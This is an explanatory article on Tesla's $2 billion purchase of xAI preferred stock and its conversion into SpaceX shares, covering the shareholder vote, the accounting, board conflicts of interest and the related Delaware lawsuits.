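# Tesla's $2 billion investment in xAI

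## The companies and the November 2025 shareholder vote

On 16 January 2026 Tesla, the American electric car maker, agreed to buy about $2 billion of preferred stock in xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also runs. Tesla disclosed the agreement on 28 January, less than three months after a shareholder proposal asking for such an investment had failed to pass. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February, and on 12 March Tesla received SpaceX shares in place of its xAI stock.

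Preferred stock is a class of shares whose contractual rights rank ahead of those of common stock, the ordinary shares that most investors hold. Its owner can often convert it into common stock.

### Three companies and one chief executive

Tesla makes electric vehicles and equipment for generating and storing energy, and had revenue of $97.7 billion in 2024. It also develops AI for self-driving cars and for a humanoid robot called Optimus. Musk has been chief executive since October 2008. In October 2025 he was also the largest shareholder, with 15.32% of the stock, about twice the holding of the fund manager Vanguard, according to Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper Tesla, Inc* (2025), which advises investors on how to vote at Tesla's annual meeting. His stake gave him a great deal of influence, but not enough votes to decide the outcome alone.

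xAI is a younger, private company that Musk founded. Its main product is the chatbot Grok, which runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write text in reply. xAI merged in 2025 with X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and a parent company, X.AI Holdings, owned both. Electrek's *Tesla investing in xAI* (2025), an openly hostile article from an electric-car news site, put xAI's reported valuation at more than $200 billion and its spending at roughly $10 billion a year. It estimated about 30 million weekly users for xAI, against 700 to 800 million for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. These are press estimates from October 2025, three months before Tesla bought in.

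SpaceX, which Musk also runs, builds rockets and operates satellites. Some Tesla investors had worried that his attention would drift to SpaceX and xAI, according to World Auto Forum's *Elon Musk’s $1 trillion Tesla pay plan wins shareholder approval*. SpaceX and xAI were still separate companies in January 2026, but SpaceX had reportedly contributed $2 billion to xAI's June 2025 fundraising (Fortune, 2025).

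A purchase of xAI stock by Tesla is a related person transaction because Musk, a director, officer and large shareholder of Tesla, has a material interest in xAI. The term covers any deal worth more than $120,000 between a company and a party in which one of the company's directors, officers or large shareholders has a material interest.

### From Musk's suggestion to Proposal Seven

Musk proposed the investment before any other shareholder did. In 2024 he suggested that Tesla put $5 billion into xAI, according to a report published after the vote by Longport, a brokerage's news service. In July 2025 he called for shareholders to decide the matter and wrote on X, "If it was up to me, Tesla would have invested in xAI long ago." The vote was likely to take place at the annual meeting in November. He ruled out a merger of the two companies.

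Shareholders acted on the suggestion, and Tesla announced on X that it had received "a number of shareholder proposals on xAI". According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's Tesla To Include Shareholder Proposal On xAI Investment In Proxy*, the company would invite the first person who had submitted a proper proposal to have it included in the proxy. A shareholder needs only to have held $2,000 of Tesla stock for three years to put an item on the ballot, and larger holders can do so sooner.

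The proposal that went forward came from Stephen Hawk, a Florida psychiatrist who held about $2,000 worth of Tesla stock, according to the trade site EVMagz. Hawk had owned several Teslas since 2013 and also had one of the company's solar roofs, and *The Wall Street Journal* called him a "superfan". He said he wrote the proposal after reading Musk's posts about a partnership between Tesla and xAI. Musk, Tesla's chief executive, stood to gain from the proposed investment.

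Hawk's proposal became Proposal Seven on the ballot for 6 November 2025. It asked the board to authorize an investment in xAI of whatever "amount and form" the directors thought fit. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network that keeps a database of shareholder resolutions, reproduces the text in *Board Authorization of an Investment in xAI at Tesla Motors*. Hawk named no sum, price or type of security, and he presented this as a merit because it left the board free to choose. A shareholder who voted yes could therefore have had in mind a token stake or Musk's $5 billion.

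Proposal Seven was also advisory, or "precatory" in legal terms. Shareholders use such a proposal to request something of the board, which may decline even if the request wins a majority or go ahead even if it fails.

Hawk argued mainly that a stake would secure Tesla's access to xAI's technology, talent and intellectual property for self-driving, robots and power-grid management. He noted that Tesla had already put Grok in its cars, and added that the stake might also make money. Electrek reasonably objected that Tesla didn't need to buy shares to get the technology, since it had installed Grok without owning any of xAI and other carmakers had signed similar partnerships with AI companies. That objection doesn't address the possible financial return, which would depend on the price Tesla paid, and Hawk's proposal didn't specify one.

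Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, called the overlap between the two companies' technology "minimal" and compared Grok in a Tesla to a third-party app such as Spotify, according to Longport's *Musk gave his time to xAI*. She said elsewhere that xAI works on large language models, while Tesla applies AI to physical products. Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas, however, wrote after the vote that investors failed to see how important xAI was to Tesla. He expected the link to become more obvious as Tesla moved further into robots and autonomous driving. Denholm and Jonas could both turn out to be right, because she was describing the products of 2025 and he was making a forecast.

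### The board's silence and Glass Lewis's advice

Tesla's board usually recommends how shareholders should vote. It opposed seven of the eight shareholder proposals on the ballot and made no recommendation on Hawk's.

Denholm said in September 2025 that the reason was that "we want to hear from shareholders" on whether Tesla should make the investment at all. Molla, in *Tesla shareholders support Musk much more than Musk's xAI*, gave a different reason, that the board wished to avoid a conflict of interest because Musk heads both companies. Electrek thought many people took the silence as tacit approval from a board that critics regard as under Musk's control. Denholm also told *The Wall Street Journal* that the board had not looked into xAI's finances or done the due diligence that an investment would require. If so, the board had little information on which to base a recommendation, and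 shareholders voted with even less.

In the proxy statement, the document a company sends to shareholders before a meeting, Tesla wrote that the board would "listen and take into consideration" the result of the vote. It added that an investment in xAI would probably be a related person transaction, and that the board would "ultimately determine" the matter in line with its fiduciary duties (the legal duty of directors to act in the company's interest) and its policy on such transactions. Musk had said that Tesla would act in accordance with shareholders' wishes, but only the proxy statement described the procedure, and it did not commit the board to follow the vote in either direction.

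Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that large investors pay for research and voting recommendations, advised them to vote against Proposal Seven, on grounds that had little to do with xAI. "While we do not necessarily disagree" with an investment, Glass Lewis wrote, the decision needed full consideration by the board and was not one for shareholders to make. It generally holds that directors know more about a company than its shareholders do, and that unless investors suspect illegal or unethical conduct, they should leave business decisions to the directors. Denholm's remark about due diligence weakens the first point, since the directors did not yet know more about xAI. But it supports leaving the decision to the board, because somebody had to examine xAI's books before Tesla bought any of it, and shareholders had no means of doing so.

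An investor who followed Glass Lewis's advice voted against Proposal Seven but may not have opposed the investment, so the votes against do not necessarily measure opposition to it.

### The count

At the meeting on 6 November, Tesla's general counsel, Brandon Ehrhart, announced that more shareholders had voted for the proposal than against it, but many had abstained. Because the vote was advisory, he said, the board would "examine the next steps in light of this level of shareholder support", according to Reportify's *Tesla will 'examine' an investment in Elon Musk's xAI*. Some outlets interpreted this as approval. Shepparton News, an Australian paper, reported that shareholders had voted in favor of the investment.

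Tesla published the full figures late the next day in a Form 8-K, which American companies file to report significant events. Shareholders cast about 1,059.0 million votes for the proposal and 916.3 million against, and 473.1 million abstained. No other item on the ballot drew half as many abstentions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025).

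Whether the proposal passed depends on what goes into the total:

| What the total includes | Total (millions) | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for and against | 1,975.3 | 53.6% |
| Votes for and against, plus abstentions | 2,448.4 | 43.3% |
| All Tesla shares outstanding | 3,325.2 | 31.8% |

The second row applies because Tesla's bylaws (its internal rules) generally treat abstentions as votes against. A majority of 2,448.4 million shares is a little over 1,224.2 million, and the proposal fell about 165 million short. It would have passed if about 35% of the abstaining shares had been voted in favor.

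Other published percentages come from the same count. The PRI database lists 53.61% in favor, excluding abstentions. Molla gives 38% for, 33% against and 17% abstaining. These add up to 88% because the total also includes broker non-votes, which are shares that brokers hold for clients who sent no voting instructions. Glass Lewis had listed the threshold as a majority of votes cast. The proposal would have passed by that standard if abstentions didn't count as votes, but it failed under Tesla's own rule.

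A shareholder made the proposal, and Tesla's directors took no position on it. Tiger Brokers' *Tesla (TSLA.US) Shareholders Reject Proposal to Invest in xAI* (2025) wrongly describes it as "a board proposal", which suggests that the directors had worked out an investment and the shareholders refused to approve it. There was no investment yet to approve.

"Rejected" is also a strong word, because more shares backed the proposal than opposed it. An unknown part of the opposition may have come from investors who agreed with Glass Lewis that the board should decide. Abstentions are even harder to interpret because they could reflect the same view, discomfort with Musk's conflict of interest, or a lack of information. Still, the proposal received much less support than Musk's pay award, worth up to $1 trillion, which about 75% of votes favored at the same meeting.

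Musk's own shares probably counted toward the xAI result. Shepparton News reported in its account of the pay award that Musk could vote his whole stake of roughly 15% after Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas. The totals on the pay items clearly included insiders' shares. *Tesla’s Shareholders Want Elon to Get Paid* (2025) excerpts a newsletter by Andrew Droste that puts support in the annual advisory vote on executive pay at 78.2% with insiders' shares and 69.2% without them. There seems to be no such figure for Proposal Seven.

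Electrek wrote before the meeting that Musk and the board "must abstain" from the xAI vote because of a pending shareholder lawsuit, but it gave no source. The vote count casts doubt on this claim, since Glass Lewis's ownership figure implies that Musk's stake was about 509 million shares, more than the total number of abstentions. The comparison isn't conclusive because the figure measures economic interest, and some of those shares may not have carried a vote.

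Tesla's totals don't show whether Musk, whose company would receive the money, voted his 509 million shares. The yes side led by only 142.7 million votes, less than a third of his stake. If he voted all his shares in favor, the remaining shareholders split roughly 550 million for and 916 million against. If he didn't vote, the entire lead came from other shareholders.

Tesla said in its filing that it would examine the next steps in light of the result, "including the high number of abstentions". It signed the agreement to buy xAI stock ten weeks later.

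## The terms of the investment and how it became a SpaceX stake

Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI's Series E preferred stock, the shares xAI was selling in its latest financing round. Tesla announced the agreement twelve days after signing it, in the shareholder update that accompanied its fourth-quarter 2025 results. It expected to close the purchase in the first quarter of 2026, subject to customary regulatory conditions.

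Tesla wrote that it was investing on "market terms" consistent with what other investors in the round had already agreed to, but it did not state the price.

Tesla and xAI also signed a framework agreement in connection with the investment. Tesla described it as building on the companies' existing relationship and setting out a way to evaluate possible AI collaborations, without committing either company to any of them. Under the stated division of labor, xAI makes digital AI products such as Grok, while Tesla puts AI into physical ones, which Tesla hoped the agreement would help it do on a large scale. In its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed the same day, Tesla also describes itself as focused on bringing AI "into the real world".

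Tesla's announcement left out most of what an investor would want to know about its preferred stock purchase. It gave no price per share or number of shares, so readers could not work out what fraction of xAI the $2 billion would buy. It did not describe the liquidation preference, which is the amount preferred holders receive before common shareholders get anything if the company is sold or wound up. It also did not disclose the rate at which the stock would convert into common stock, or any voting rights or rights to see xAI's financial information. Private companies often keep such terms confidential. Readers could calculate the price later because SpaceX published the number of shares Tesla ended up with.

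### The Series E round

xAI had announced the Series E round on 6 January 2026, ten days before Tesla signed. It had aimed to raise $15 billion and raised $20 billion. The investors it named included Valor Equity Partners, StepStone Group, Fidelity, Baron Capital, the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund. The chipmaker Nvidia and the network-equipment maker Cisco also took part, and xAI called them strategic investors, a label for companies that have a business interest in the one they are funding.

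The round valued xAI at about $230 billion, according to press reports. If that figure excluded the new money, xAI was worth about $250 billion afterwards, and Tesla's $2 billion would have bought about 0.8% of it.

Tesla's $2 billion investment equaled a tenth of the announced $20 billion total, but it is unclear whether that total included it. xAI had described the round as complete before Tesla signed, while Tesla described its purchase as part of the same round.

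Tesla could easily afford the investment. The company held $44.059 billion in cash, cash equivalents and short-term investments at the end of 2025, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), and the $2 billion purchase cost about 4.5% of that. The purchase was also well below the $5 billion Musk had suggested in 2024.

The $2 billion investment equaled a little over half of Tesla's 2025 net income of $3,794 million, and about a third of that year's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) of $6,220 million. In the first quarter of 2026, when Tesla paid for the stake, its free cash flow was $1,444 million, less than the purchase price. Tesla's cash and short-term investments still rose slightly, to $44,743 million, partly because of new borrowing.

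### From xAI stock to SpaceX stock

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February, five days after Tesla announced its investment and before that investment had met its regulatory condition. American antitrust law requires the buyer of a large stake to notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing the deal. SpaceX issued its shares to Tesla on 12 March, after the waiting period ended.

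Tesla's accounts record the deal as a purchase of SpaceX equity and list no purchase of xAI stock. The cash flow statement in Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter has a single line for it, "Purchase of SpaceX equity investment", for $2,002 million.

According to SpaceX's S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling stock to the public, Tesla received about 3.8 million Class A common shares, which became 18,990,195 after SpaceX split each share into five. Tesla's $2 billion investment works out to about $526.60 a share before the split, or $105.30 after it.

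Those figures fit the reported terms of the merger. SpaceX valued itself at $1 trillion, or $526.59 a share, and xAI at $250 billion, or $75.46 a share. Each xAI share therefore became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, since 0.1433 times $526.59 is $75.46. Applying the same terms to an investment of exactly $2 billion gives Tesla's holding:

- $2,000,000,000 divided by $75.46 is 26,504,108 xAI shares.
- 26,504,108 multiplied by 0.1433 is 3,798,039 SpaceX shares, to the nearest whole share.
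- 3,798,039 multiplied by 5 is 18,990,195 shares after the split.

The result exactly matches the share count in the S-1. Tesla therefore broke even on the exchange, receiving SpaceX shares worth the $2 billion it had agreed to invest in xAI.

It also suggests that the unpublished price of the Series E stock was $75.46 a share. The reported valuations support this, since $230 billion plus $20 billion of new money equals the $250 billion at which SpaceX bought xAI. But the arithmetic doesn't prove it, because SpaceX and Tesla could have converted the $2 billion at the merger price regardless of the Series E price, and the share count would be the same.

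### Common stock in place of preferred

Tesla had agreed to buy preferred stock in xAI but received common stock in SpaceX, a much larger business. It gave up the liquidation preference and any other contractual protections of the Series E stock.

The preference was probably not worth much. It matters only when a company is sold or wound up and the preference would pay its holders more than converting to common stock, and investors had just valued xAI at many times what the round raised. Preferred stock also usually converts into common stock when a company goes public, so Tesla would probably have lost the protection anyway if xAI had listed its shares. But xAI was spending heavily, and an investor worried about a collapse would have wanted to keep the preference.

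In return, Tesla got a share of SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses. After SpaceX's initial public offering (IPO) in June 2026, Tesla's stake also had a daily market price. Listed shares are much easier to value than preferred stock in a private company, and usually easier to sell.

The exchange also changed what Tesla's money was invested in. At the merger valuations, xAI made up a fifth of the combined company, so about $400 million of Tesla's $2 billion was in xAI and the other $1.6 billion was in SpaceX's existing rocket and satellite business. Hawk had proposed investing in xAI on the basis of its technology, so shareholders who supported the proposal for that reason ended up with most of the investment in a different business.

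Tesla's percentage stake also shrank, from about 0.8% of xAI to about 0.16% of a company valued at $1.25 trillion. On 15 October 2026 there were 8,246,541,218 Class A and 5,334,522,491 Class B shares outstanding, according to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026). If Tesla hasn't bought or sold any shares since, its stake has slipped further, to 0.14% of the total.

### How Tesla accounts for the stake

American accounting rules presume that an investor has "significant influence" over a company when it holds 20% or more of the voting stock. Below that level, they presume it does not, unless there is evidence of influence. Tesla owns less than 1% of SpaceX, but it concluded that it should be presumed to have significant influence because Elon Musk is chief executive of both companies.

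An investor with significant influence over a company normally uses the equity method. The investor records the investment at cost, then adds its share of the company's profits or subtracts its share of the losses, and ignores the stock price unless the investment permanently loses value. Under this method, Tesla, with 0.14% of SpaceX, would have recorded a loss of about $1.4 million for every $1 billion SpaceX lost.

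Tesla instead chose the fair value option, which the rules allow. It carries the stake at its current market value and reports every rise or fall as a gain or loss in its earnings, even though it has sold nothing. On 31 March 2026, when SpaceX was still private, Tesla valued the stake at $2,002 million, the same as it paid, and recorded no gain.

The choice affected Tesla's results in the next quarter. In the three months to 30 June, Tesla recorded an unrealized gain of $1,005 million on SpaceX, or $763 million after tax. Net income fell 5% from a year earlier to $1,114 million, and the after-tax gain made up more than two-thirds of it. Without the gain, net income would have fallen 70% to $351 million.

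Tesla disclosed the gain separately, excluded it from its adjusted profit figures, and subtracted it when calculating operating cash flow, since no cash had come in. Free cash flow that quarter was minus $1,092 million. INDmoney, an investing platform, correctly noted that the $763 million did not come from selling cars, and anyone who looked only at the headline profit would have misjudged the quarter.

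Alphabet, Google's parent company, also owns SpaceX shares and reported a gain on them in the same quarter. The accounting analyst Usvyatsky (2026) compared the two companies in *Tesla's Investment in SpaceX* and found that Alphabet used the quoted market price after the IPO, while Tesla applied an "unusual valuation discount". Tesla therefore valued its SpaceX shares below their market price.

Such a discount is unusual, partly because accounting rules have barred public companies since 2024 from marking down shares for a contractual ban on selling, such as the lock-up that existing shareholders often accept before an IPO. A company can still apply a discount if the restriction is a feature of the shares themselves and would also bind a buyer. The discount made Tesla's second-quarter gain smaller than it would have been at the market price. If the reason for the discount goes away, Tesla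 will record the difference as a further gain even if SpaceX's stock price doesn't move.

### What the stake has been worth

Before the IPO, SpaceX assumed a price of $135 a share in an amended S-1. At that price, Tesla's shares would have been worth about $2.56 billion, 28% more than Tesla paid.

Adding the second-quarter gain to the March value gives about $3,007 million for 30 June, or roughly $158 a share. The market price that day must have been higher, because this figure reflects the discount.

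The effect of the SpaceX stake on third-quarter profit is less clear. Tesla's net income fell 44% from a year earlier to $787 million, or 22 cents a share, according to *Tesla's Q3 profit drops as it prepares for possible merger* (Condon, 2026). Adjusted earnings, which exclude certain items, were 48 cents a share, 26 cents more than the reported figure. In the second quarter the difference was only one cent, because excluding the SpaceX gain lowered adjusted earnings by 22 cents a share, offsetting most of what Tesla added back for stock-based pay. The wider gap suggests that SpaceX did not raise profit by nearly as much in the third quarter.

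The balance sheet in Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter has no separate line for SpaceX. The stake is most likely included in "other non-current assets", which grew from $5,045 million at the end of 2025 to $12,599 million on 30 September. That increase is far too large to come from SpaceX alone.

SpaceX's stock has since fallen, trading at $127.44 on 27 November, down from $145.23 thirty days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). The table shows the value of Tesla's 18,990,195 shares at these prices, with all prices adjusted for the split.

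| Date | Basis | Price per share | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2026 | Merger price | $105.32 | $2.00 billion |
| 31 March 2026 | Tesla's accounts | $105.42 | $2.00 billion |
| Before the June IPO | Price assumed in the amended S-1 | $135.00 | $2.56 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | March value plus second-quarter gain | about $158 | $3.01 billion |
| 28 October 2026 | Market price | $145.23 | $2.76 billion |
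| 27 November 2026 | Market price | $127.44 | $2.42 billion |

At the late November price, Tesla's stake was worth about $420 million more than it had invested, a pre-tax return of 21% in a little over eight months, but nearly $590 million less than the value Tesla reported for the end of June. Every $10 change in SpaceX's stock price changes Tesla's pre-tax profit by about $190 million, a large amount for a company that earned $787 million after tax in its latest quarter.

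The stake may not last long as a separate investment. According to Condon, Musk said in October that Tesla and SpaceX had both set up special committees to discuss a merger, but cautioned that many hurdles remained. If the companies merged, Tesla's SpaceX shares would become a holding within a single company and would stop producing gains or losses in its accounts.

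## Board approval, conflicts of interest and objections

Tesla has a written policy for deals with insiders, and its xAI investment clearly fell under it. Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, an amendment to its annual report, explains how the policy works.

The policy covers any related person transaction above $120,000, including deals by Tesla's subsidiaries and deals in which the insider has only an indirect interest. Deals open to all Tesla employees are exempt. The $2 billion purchase was far above the threshold, and Musk ran the seller, xAI.

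The Audit Committee, a standing committee of independent directors, makes the decision. It considers, "among other factors", the size of the related person's interest and whether the terms are at least as favorable as those an unaffiliated third party could generally get in similar circumstances. It can approve the deal, reject it or ask for more information. Tesla then discloses the deal in its filings, as securities rules require.

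The committee only has to consider how a deal's terms compare with an outsider's, so it could approve a deal that compares badly. The comparison also doesn't address whether the company needs what it is buying. As Tesla describes it, the policy doesn't require a shareholder vote or an outside adviser, however large the deal.

### What Tesla disclosed about the approval

The amendment lists the purchase among Tesla's related person transactions, with the date of the agreement, the amount and the later switch to SpaceX stock. It gives neither the date of the Audit Committee's approval nor the members' reasons. The committee very probably approved the purchase, because securities rules require a company to identify any such deal for which it did not follow its own policy, and Tesla identified none.

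Tesla's account of the deal there also mentions none of the extra safeguards that companies often use when a chief executive is on both sides:

- a special committee, which is a temporary group of directors with no stake in the deal, usually with its own lawyers and bankers
- an outside financial adviser
- a fairness opinion, in which a bank states in writing that the price is fair
- a recusal, meaning that a conflicted director stays out of the discussion and the vote

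Musk does not sit on the Audit Committee, so he had no vote there. Tesla has not said whether he took part in other board discussions of the purchase, who negotiated for the company, or whether the committee used an adviser. The committee may still have had one, since companies don't have to describe every step of a review.

Tesla has used special committees for other decisions involving Musk. In 2024 it formed one to consider its legal move to Texas and Musk's 2018 pay award. In material sent to shareholders, committee member Kathleen Wilson-Thompson said the board had created it "out of an abundance of caution", although most directors were already independent. In 2025 the board formed another committee, advised by a consulting firm, to consider Musk's new pay award. In 2026 a third handled merger talks with SpaceX, which ended without agreement on 7 December, according to Tesla's *Form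 8-K* (2026).

Those decisions were all larger than the $2 billion xAI investment, which may be why Tesla used the ordinary procedure for it. But the board had said before the November vote that it hadn't examined xAI's finances. If the directors began examining them only after the vote, they had about ten weeks before Tesla signed.

Musk is also SpaceX's chief executive, so buying SpaceX stock instead of xAI stock would seem to need separate approval from Tesla's Audit Committee. Tesla wrote only that its right to buy xAI stock "was converted" under the merger agreement. It did not say whether the committee reviewed the new investment or whether Tesla could have refused it.

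### The directors and their investments

The Audit Committee had four members in April 2026: Robyn Denholm, who chairs both the committee and the board; Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb; Jack Hartung, a former finance chief of the restaurant chain Chipotle; and James Murdoch, who runs the investment company Lupa Systems. Tesla published this list about three months after it signed the xAI agreement.

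Tesla's board considers all four directors independent under Nasdaq's listing rules. Those rules mainly concern a director's ties to Tesla, such as a job or large payments. A director can meet them and still have reasons to favor Musk or one of his other companies.

Tesla disclosed that seven of its nine directors, or investment funds connected to them, had made minority investments in companies or funds where other Tesla directors are founders, significant shareholders or managers, or with which Tesla has had certain relationships. The seven are Gebbia, Hartung, Murdoch, Ira Ehrenpreis, JB Straubel, Elon Musk and his brother Kimbal. The board concluded that none of the investments was material enough to impede the independent judgment of the five other than the Musks.

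Three of the four Audit Committee members are therefore on the list. Tesla did not name the companies or give any amounts, so shareholders have to take the board's conclusion on trust. They cannot tell whether the holdings are small stakes in large funds, which would hardly affect anyone's vote, or large stakes in companies that gained from the deal, which could.

The list leaves out only Denholm and Wilson-Thompson, who were the two members of the 2025 special committee on Musk's pay. The board could have asked them to judge the xAI purchase too.

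Hartung is also connected to Tesla through a son-in-law, who works there as a program manager and earned about $150,000 in 2025. Tesla disclosed this too, noting that the son-in-law had worked there since 2016, long before Hartung joined the board. This connection has little obvious bearing on xAI.

A more direct overlap with Musk's companies appeared later. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* that the chair of Tesla's compensation committee sat on SpaceX's board. That committee sets executives' pay but doesn't approve related person transactions, so the overlap matters more to Musk's pay and to any SpaceX dealings that come before the full board.

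### Musk's incentive

Musk owned part of the buyer and part of the seller. If Tesla paid too much, he lost money as a Tesla shareholder and gained it as an xAI shareholder. Let V be the amount by which Tesla overpaid, x Musk's share of xAI and t his share of Tesla. Then, approximately:

Musk's net gain = V × (x − t)

If Tesla overpaid for its xAI shares by an amount V, it transferred V from its own shareholders to xAI's existing owners. Musk belongs to both groups. If he owns a fraction x of xAI and t of Tesla, he gains xV and loses tV, so he comes out ahead when x is larger than t. If Tesla underpaid, V is negative and he has a net loss when x is larger than t.

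Tesla reported that Musk's stake in the company was 20.3% at the end of 2025. This is higher than the 15.32% Glass Lewis gave in October, mainly because it includes 304 million shares he could acquire by exercising stock options. Tesla's figure excludes the 423.7 million restricted shares in his 2025 pay award, which he keeps only if Tesla meets certain targets. Including all of them would raise his stake to about 29%.

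xAI was a private company and did not have to publish a list of its owners, so the table uses a range of assumed values for Musk's share. It supposes that Tesla overpaid by 10%, or $200 million.

| Musk's assumed share of xAI | Minus his 20.3% of Tesla | Musk's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20.3% | 0 | $0 |
| 30% | 9.7% | $19.4 million |
| 40% | 19.7% | $39.4 million |
| 50% | 29.7% | $59.4 million |

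Tesla's other shareholders would lose $159.4 million in every row, because they own the remaining 79.7% of the company.

The $59 million Musk would gain is small next to his fortune, so it is unlikely to be why he wanted the deal. He had a bigger reason, which the formula leaves out. xAI needed a lot of cash, and $2 billion helped it even if Tesla paid a fair price. But the formula does show that Musk's interests differed from those of Tesla's other shareholders, who had nothing to gain from a high price unless they also owned xAI.

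The SpaceX merger reduced the amount Tesla would lose if it had overpaid for xAI. Suppose that xAI was worth $200 billion when the merger valued it at $250 billion, and that SpaceX's valuation of $1 trillion was correct. Tesla's $2 billion of xAI stock would have been worth $1.6 billion, a loss of $400 million. The same $2 billion in the combined company would have been worth $1.92 billion, a loss of $80 million. For the $80 million loss, x in the formula becomes Musk's share of SpaceX.

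### Objections to the deal

One complaint was that Tesla invested after its shareholders had declined to ask for the investment. Founded's *The move comes despite Tesla's shareholders pushing back* reported that the deal revived governance concerns for this reason. Tesla's answer is in the proxy statement it sent out before the vote, which left the decision to the board whatever the result. More shares also supported the proposal than opposed it. This is a good defense of the board's right to act, but it is hard to reconcile with Musk's earlier assurance that Tesla would follow its shareholders' wishes.

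The shareholder vote on Proposal Seven gave the directors little legal protection, however, because the proposal contained no deal terms and failed. Texas law protects a contract in which a director has an interest if shareholders or disinterested directors approve it knowing the material facts, or if it is fair to the company. The protection for this deal therefore has to come from the Audit Committee's approval or from the fairness of the terms.

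Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk's xAI cash furnace* (2026) made the sharpest criticism of Musk's position on both sides of the deal. Tesla shareholders were already suing Musk for building xAI with talent and resources that they believed belonged to Tesla. Electrek compared the investment to paying for a ride from someone accused of stealing your car. It added that the shareholders wanted a court to make Musk give Tesla his xAI stake, so in their view Tesla was buying shares in a company it should already have owned much of.

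The comparison assumes that the accusation is true, and no court has decided that. Tesla also didn't give up the claim by buying the shares. If the plaintiffs win, Tesla could receive Musk's stake or damages on top of what it bought. But the lawsuit gave the Audit Committee an extra reason for caution, and a public explanation of how the committee had handled the claim would have helped.

Before the deal, United States Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in *Letter to Tesla Board re Musk Conflicts of Interest* that Musk had given X priority over Tesla for scarce Nvidia chips, which both companies needed for AI. Musk blamed logistical difficulties. Her letter was not an objection to the investment, but it warned the directors of the conflict.

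Tesla's main assurance about the price was that it had invested on "market terms" that other investors had already accepted. This is a sensible test, and the list of investors partly supports Tesla's assurance. Fidelity, for example, was investing its clients' money and the Qatar Investment Authority its country's, and both could have declined.

Some of the other investors were less independent. Antonio Gracias, who founded Valor Equity Partners, is a longtime associate of Musk's and a former Tesla director. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so it could benefit from xAI's spending even if the shares did badly. An investor that already owned xAI stock would also have welcomed a high price for the new shares. These interests don't make the price wrong, but they mean that fewer independent buyers had tested it than the size of the round suggests.

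Matching the other investors' terms would satisfy the comparison in Tesla's policy, but it wouldn't show whether a car company should have bought the shares, because a fund can spread its money over many start-ups and Tesla's shareholders can buy AI stocks themselves.

xAI was also losing money quickly. Electrek cited reports that it was spending about $1 billion a month more than it took in, at which rate Tesla's money would last two months and the whole $20 billion round less than two years. Fortune had pointed out in 2025 that a stake in xAI would also expose Tesla's investors to X. xAI had acquired the social network at a valuation of $33 billion, $11 billion less than in Musk's own takeover, and Fortune thought the deal looked like a bailout.

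On Tesla's earnings call in January, Musk defended the investment as strategic. Storyboard18's *Tesla to invest $2 billion in Elon Musk's xAI* reports his argument that Tesla could do many things itself but that xAI could speed up some of them. The trade publication Capacity quoted him as asking, "why should we not do that?" His argument is a good reason to work with xAI but a weaker reason to buy its shares, an objection Electrek had raised before the vote.

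Tesla's large cash reserves are a better answer to worries about xAI's losses. The stake has since gained value, but this is weak evidence about whether the original decision was sound, because most of the money ended up in rockets and satellites.

Tesla signed the investment agreement on 16 January, and SpaceX bought xAI 17 days later. A merger of that size normally takes longer than 17 days to prepare, and Musk ran both SpaceX and xAI, so he probably knew that a merger was possible when Tesla signed. Tesla hasn't disclosed whether the Audit Committee also knew.

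If the committee's members knew about the coming merger between xAI and SpaceX, they could judge the investment as a likely way to acquire a stake in SpaceX, which was about to become much more valuable as a listed company. If they didn't know, they approved an investment in an AI company without knowing that it would probably become a stake in SpaceX. Tesla seems to have lost nothing in the exchange itself, since the merger terms gave it SpaceX stock worth the full $2 billion, but the committee's approval would not have been informed.

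### The Delaware lawsuits

The lawsuits that Electrek described began in 2024, when Tesla was still a Delaware corporation. They were derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. Any money recovered goes to the company.

Shareholders filed three derivative suits within three weeks, two of which concerned xAI. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026) summarizes the claims. On 10 June 2024 a Rhode Island public pension fund accused Musk of usurping a corporate opportunity, meaning taking for himself a business he should have offered to Tesla. It also accused him of hiring Tesla employees to work for Twitter and xAI. Three days later the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two other shareholders added claims that he had diverted microchips from Tesla to X and xAI, and had used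 Tesla's data to develop xAI's products. Both xAI suits accused the other directors of failing to supervise him. The earliest suit, from the shareholder Michael Perry, concerned Musk's sales of Tesla stock.

Tesla had announced in April 2024 that it planned to reincorporate in Texas and adopt a bylaw requiring all derivative suits to be brought in Texas courts. Shareholders approved the move on 13 June, a few hours after the last of the three suits was filed. The defendants then asked the Delaware court to apply the new bylaw to all three.

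Vice Chancellor Bonnie David took over the cases in early April 2026 and dismissed them on 13 April. She rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the old bylaw, which required them to sue in Delaware, should govern suits filed while it was in force. She reasoned that shareholders know a company can change its bylaws, so they have no permanent right to a particular court. Tesla had announced the Texas bylaw before anyone sued, and it took effect before the defendants had appeared in court. The title of Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects Race to the Courthouse* (2026) refers to the plaintiffs' attempt to file before the vote.

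The plaintiffs also argued that Texas law would treat them worse. David declined to compare the two states' laws and wrote that Tesla's shareholders had chosen Texas. She did not decide whether Musk had taken xAI from Tesla.

The pension funds and the other plaintiffs appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 13 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If the plaintiffs lose, they can try again in Texas, but they would have to satisfy its rules on who may sue. Tesla has conceded that Delaware law would still govern the merits of any claims there about events before the move.

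### Suing in Texas

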